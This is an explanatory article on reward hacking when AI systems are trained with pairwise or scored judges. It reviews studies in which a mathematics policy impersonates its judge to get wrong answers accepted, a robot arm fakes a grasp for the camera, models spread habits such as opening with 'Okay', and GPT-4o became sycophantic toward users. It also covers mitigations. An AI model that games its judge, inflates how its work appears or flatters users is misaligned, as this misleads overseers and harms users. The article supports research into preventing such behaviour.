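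In *ReinDriveGen*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested more cleanly how the format affects a judge's accuracy. They generated driving videos of rare events for which they had no real footage, such as a car spinning on the spot or rolling over. They built two judges of how realistic a vehicle looks, both on the same frozen image network. One scored a single picture and the other compared two. On test pairs, the pairwise judge picked the better picture 95% of the time and the scoring judge 91%, so comparing removed almost half the errors.

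They then trained the video model with each judge for 200 steps on five scenarios. The vehicles looked better with the pairwise judge, and the scores sometimes led to reward hacking, but they support this only with sample images, not measurements. In their main experiment, the same preference model supplied both the reward and the measure of progress.

The work of Zhang and colleagues also shows how easily a pairwise judge can learn the wrong thing. To get training pairs without human labels, they generated each video three times with less and less guidance, and labelled the vehicles from the better-guided video as better. A network could do well on such pairs just by choosing the sharper picture. Comparing pictures would not by itself have removed this shortcut, so they changed the training data by blurring some of the better pictures and sharpening some of the worse ones.

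### When the judge is biased the same way every time

The strongest warning comes from a small Google DeepMind experiment reported in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a language model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve mathematics problems. The reward came from a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which read each solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress, so they could see when the policy was solving problems and when it was getting wrong answers accepted.

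The policy soon began to fool the judge often, and its reward rose while its accuracy fell. It wrote comments in which it impersonated the judge, used authoritative language and declared problems flawed. About 90% of its solutions included impersonation by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%.

The researchers hoped that a judge would be harder to fool if it saw a correct solution next to a wrong one. They showed the judge two solutions to the same problem and gave a reward of 1 to the one it picked and 0 to the other. The policy hacked this reward faster than the original reward. Kenton and colleagues explain that the comparisons trained the policy more efficiently towards what the judge liked, but the judge often preferred a solution for reasons other than correctness.

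This preliminary test used the full dataset without setting aside problems for validation, and the researchers didn't study the solutions in detail. They did make the comparison with single-answer judging fair by using the same data for both and matching the number of judgements, with seven votes instead of eight. The result is a good reason to test comparisons before relying on them, but it comes from one judge and one kind of task.

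One likely cause is that a forced choice always produces a winner, even when correctness can't decide it. Suppose 70% of the policy's solutions are right. If two solutions are independent, both are right 49% of the time and both are wrong 9% of the time, so correctness can't separate them in 58% of pairs. Real pairs answer the same problem, which makes such ties more common. A judge who scores the solutions separately can pass both or fail both, giving neither an advantage. A judge who has to choose must use something else, such as confidence or length, and training then reinforces it. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* found that irrelevant features changed far more comparisons than scores, which fits this explanation.

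Giving the judge more information did help. In debate training, a second copy of the policy criticises each solution before the judge votes, and gets more reward when the judge rejects the solution. The judge stayed accurate for much longer. The policy's peak accuracy on new problems was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the policy trained on the correct answers. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and only half of each batch to train the solver, so slower training may explain some of the delay in hacking. The critic learned to exploit the judge too. Without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time.

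Bias persists just as much when the comparisons come from experts. As Baldo and colleagues trained a counselling model using a reward model based on clinical psychologists' preferences, the share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. In a separate creative-writing run, with a reward model trained on people's preferences between stories, nearly every story eventually contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. In both cases the reward kept rising after scores on outside benchmarks had begun to fall.

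More comparisons didn't solve the problem. Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 pairs to the counselling model's original 30,000, each containing a good reply and one that showed a known fault. The retrained reward model was hardly more accurate on test pairs (78.61%, up from 78.48%), and the policy hacked it too, mostly in new ways. The researchers chose the preferred replies using the old reward model's scores rather than new human judgements, so the added pairs may have passed on some of that model's other biases.

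### Why images and mathematics gave opposite results

The two findings are consistent if the image experiment mostly corrected noise and the mathematics experiment revealed bias. Noise pushes training in a different direction at each update, so its total effect over T updates grows roughly as √T, while bias always pushes in the same direction, so its effect grows as T. If the noise in one update is ten times as strong as the bias, their total effects are equal after 100 updates, but after 10,000 the bias has ten times the effect.

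Fooling the judge by impersonating it is also easier to learn than mathematics, because the same trick works on every problem, while mathematics needs different reasoning for each one. Kenton and colleagues suggest that this is why rewards from a language-model judge carried over to new problems better than rewards for correct answers did.

How much comparisons help also depends on what is being judged. A mathematical answer is right or wrong, so a judge can mark each solution separately, and comparing adds little. Image quality has no natural pass mark, and comparing two images side by side reveals differences that a score can miss.

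Wang and colleagues' images became steadily darker, which requires a judge biased towards dark images, because random errors, even when magnified, would favour dark images in some groups and bright ones in others. Normalisation can amplify that bias, but reward hacking doesn't depend on normalisation. Baldo and colleagues didn't divide by the standard deviation, and their policies still hacked the reward.

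### Whether optimising preferences avoids reward hacking

Munos and colleagues write that optimising preferences directly, without a learned score for each answer, has "the potential to avoid reward hacking". They mean preference-based training in general, not the algorithm called direct preference optimisation. They make the remark while reviewing earlier work and offer no evidence for it there.

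Using comparisons directly removes one source of error, which is reducing them to a single score for each answer. Such scores can't represent a cycle, where judges prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and they depend on which answers the data contain. A policy can gain from both errors. A preference model avoids them by predicting which of two answers judges would prefer, but it still has to be trained, and it can learn the judges' biases.

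Suppose an honest answer has a quality of 1 and a flattering one has a quality of 0, but judges add 2 for flattery, so they compare totals of 1 and 2. If the preference model applies the logistic function to the gap, the flattering answer wins σ(1), or 73%, of the comparisons. With only these two answers available, the equilibrium policy and a policy trained on a fitted score both always give the flattering one.

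Munos and colleagues' results support at most the limited claim, because their policies' lead over the reward-model baseline shrank or disappeared when PaLM 2 was the judge.

### When the judge can't see what matters

In 2017, Amodei and colleagues found that a simulated robot arm had learned to fool the people comparing clips of it. Instead of grasping an object, as the task required, the arm placed its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it.

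Neither more comparisons nor more careful judges would have helped. Suppose an honest attempt succeeds, and looks successful, 70% of the time, while the trick always looks successful. The judge picks the trick when the honest attempt fails and can only guess when both clips look successful, so the trick wins 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5, or 65%, of the comparisons. Knowing about the trick wouldn't help the judge, because a real grasp and a fake one look the same from that angle. Scoring each clip instead of comparing pairs would have the same problem.

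The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which let the judges estimate depth. They did not change how the judges answered.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) generalise the problem in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They assume that a judge sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and compares outcomes by how good they probably were. Training then favours the policy with the highest apparent value. Let J be a policy's true average value, E⁺ the average amount by which the judge overestimates it, and E⁻ the average amount by which the judge underestimates it. The apparent value is

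J + E⁺ − E⁻.

Suppose training finds a policy that looks at least as good as the truly best one but is actually worse. Its J is lower, so its E⁺ must be higher or its E⁻ must be lower. The policy must either make bad results look better than they are, which Lang and colleagues call "deceptive inflation", or spend effort on making good results more visible, which they call "overjustification". For example, an agent that installs software might hide the error messages or fill the log with unnecessary detail to prove that it is working.

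For the robot arm, suppose a real grasp is worth 1 and the judge believes that 80% of clips that look successful are real. The trick has a true value of 0 and an apparent value of 0.8, all of which is overestimation. The honest attempt has a true value of 0.7 but an apparent value of 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56.

Lang and colleagues also ask what a developer can recover by modelling what the judge sees and believes. In some cases, the comparisons then determine the true values up to a constant. In others, several rewards explain the same comparisons, and no amount of the same kind of data can distinguish them.

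A judge can also miss a pattern that is spread over many outcomes. A person comparing two counselling replies has no reason to object to one that starts with "Okay", and no single pair reveals that most of the replies start this way. Baldo and colleagues let the policy write up to four replies in a conversation with a simulated patient, so that the reward model had the earlier replies as context when it scored each new one. The policy still hacked the reward model, partly with the same habits, so showing a judge more replies is not enough if the judge doesn't penalize the habits in them.

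### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

Chatbot users see the reply but not its later effects on them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that went wrong in this way. After the release on 25 April 2025, the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

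The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each rating applies to a single reply, so this isn't a case of training on comparisons going wrong.

Before the release, OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their preferences between replies shown side by side, and how they used the product. The results seemed good. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users liked it. OpenAI doesn't report the side-by-side preferences separately, so they may have been less misleading than the ratings. But the case shows that measures of immediate approval can miss a serious fault, even when several are used together.

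In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. Like the white lines in the grasping task, this is meant to change what the feedback covers. Asking users to compare replies instead of rating them would not have shown how they felt a month later.

### When small and large differences count alike

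Comparisons create this fault whenever the developer keeps only the winner, as the earlier examples of harmed minorities and rare disasters showed.

*ReinDriveGen* deals with part of the problem. It makes 16 videos of each scene and compares every vehicle in every frame across all 120 pairs of videos. A win counts only if the preference model is more than 85% confident. If a vehicle looks slightly better than its counterparts in the other 15 videos and the model is 80% confident each time, its win rate is 0% instead of 100%. The threshold keeps the policy from learning from differences that may not be real.

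But the threshold can't separate large differences from moderate ones. A badly deformed car and a car with slightly wrong reflections both lose outright if the model is confident about them. Zhang and colleagues partly account for how much each difference matters by weighting each vehicle by its area in the picture, but they chose that weight themselves rather than deriving it from comparisons.

### Using comparisons to repair a written reward

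Scores and comparisons have different faults, so combining them often makes more sense than choosing one. A hand-written reward can record that a collision is a thousand times worse than a late arrival. It usually fails because its author overlooked something, and comparisons are good at revealing such omissions.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the written reward and learn a correction g to add to it:

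repaired reward = written reward + g.

Their method repeats four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current version of the reward.
2. Pair its trajectories with those of a reference policy, such as one that imitates human drivers.
3. Ask which trajectory in each pair is better.
4. Adjust g until the repaired reward predicts the answers.

In one test, the agent controls a fleet of cars on a motorway, and the written reward is the average speed. The agent learns to block the slip road to keep slower cars from joining. Suppose the written reward gives this behaviour 10 and human-like driving 8, but the judge prefers the human-like driving. The correction could subtract 3 from the first score or add 3 to the second. The method favours subtracting, because written rewards often fail by scoring some unforeseen behaviour too highly. Adding 3 would also reward any mistakes in the human-like driving.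 When the written reward already ranks a pair correctly, the method tries not to change the scores.

The researchers tested their method on traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and a small grid world in which the agent waters tomatoes. After two rounds of repair, in three of the four tasks it did better than every alternative, including methods that learned a reward from comparisons alone. In traffic it tied with one of those methods. By the end it matched or beat every alternative in all four tasks, averaged over three training runs, and the final policy was better than the reference policy in each task. Using the ordinary log-loss, without the preference for subtracting, gave worse and less stable results.

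Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues simulated the preferences from the true reward, with some random error, over complete trajectories. The simulated judge therefore had no consistent bias and had all the relevant information. The experiments show that comparisons from such a judge can repair a faulty reward formula, but they did not test a judge that was biased or lacked information. Even with this judge, training on the repaired insulin reward for much longer eventually made the results worse.

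### Adding penalties as faults appear

Baldo and colleagues start from the opposite end. Their main reward comes from comparisons, and they add written rules to correct it during training. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 of the policy's recent answers with their scores, looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage, and can write one new penalty. A second, smaller model then checks every answer against the current list. The reward becomes

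r(a) − 0.5 × (number of penalties that a triggers),

where r(a) is the reward model's score. A penalty leaves the list when none of the sampled answers triggers it any more.

The list for counselling grew to 20 penalties over 200 training steps. The habit of starting with "Okay" spread just as it had without penalties, until a penalty covered it. Rare habits disappeared within a few steps, while common ones persisted at a low rate. By the end, replies averaged more than four of the listed habits after training without penalties and fewer than two after training with them.

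| Training | Counselling, best | Counselling, final | Creative writing, best | Creative writing, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Reward model with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

These figures come from outside benchmarks, not the reward model. GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and graded the counselling benchmark, so its grades could have favoured the penalised policy. But the researchers repeated the grading with other models, and with Kimi-K3 the gap in the final scores was slightly larger (4.06 against 3.54).

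The penalties are judgements of single answers. They work here because each one targets a specific fault, such as asking several questions at once, which is easier to judge consistently than a reply's overall quality. They can also record a pattern across many answers that comparing two answers would not reveal. However, the method works only after a habit has started to spread, and only if the language model identifies it as a fault. A false claim that both the reward model and the checker accept as true would go unpenalised.

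### Checking whether comparisons can fix a fault

A developer can often identify the fault with a small test before paying for a new set of comparisons.

| What to try | What would reveal a fault | Would comparisons fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ask several people to pick good outcomes without a written rule | They agree, but nobody can write a formula that matches their choices | Yes, although grades might too |
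| Have the judge score the same outcomes twice | The marks change about as much as they differ between outcomes | Probably, if the judge can see the differences side by side |
| Convert the existing scores to win rates and train again | Training becomes more stable with the same judge | Partly, and the conversion may be enough |
| Change only the tone, length or brightness of one outcome | The judge changes the verdict | No, and comparing may make it worse |
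| Give the judge another camera angle, test results or a report on later effects | The judge changes the verdict | No; the judge needs that information during training |
| Look at the worst losses as well as the number of losses | A few are far more serious than the rest | No; add a separate penalty for serious harm |
| Measure quality independently as training continues | The reward rises while quality falls | Not by itself; stop and find out what the policy is exploiting |
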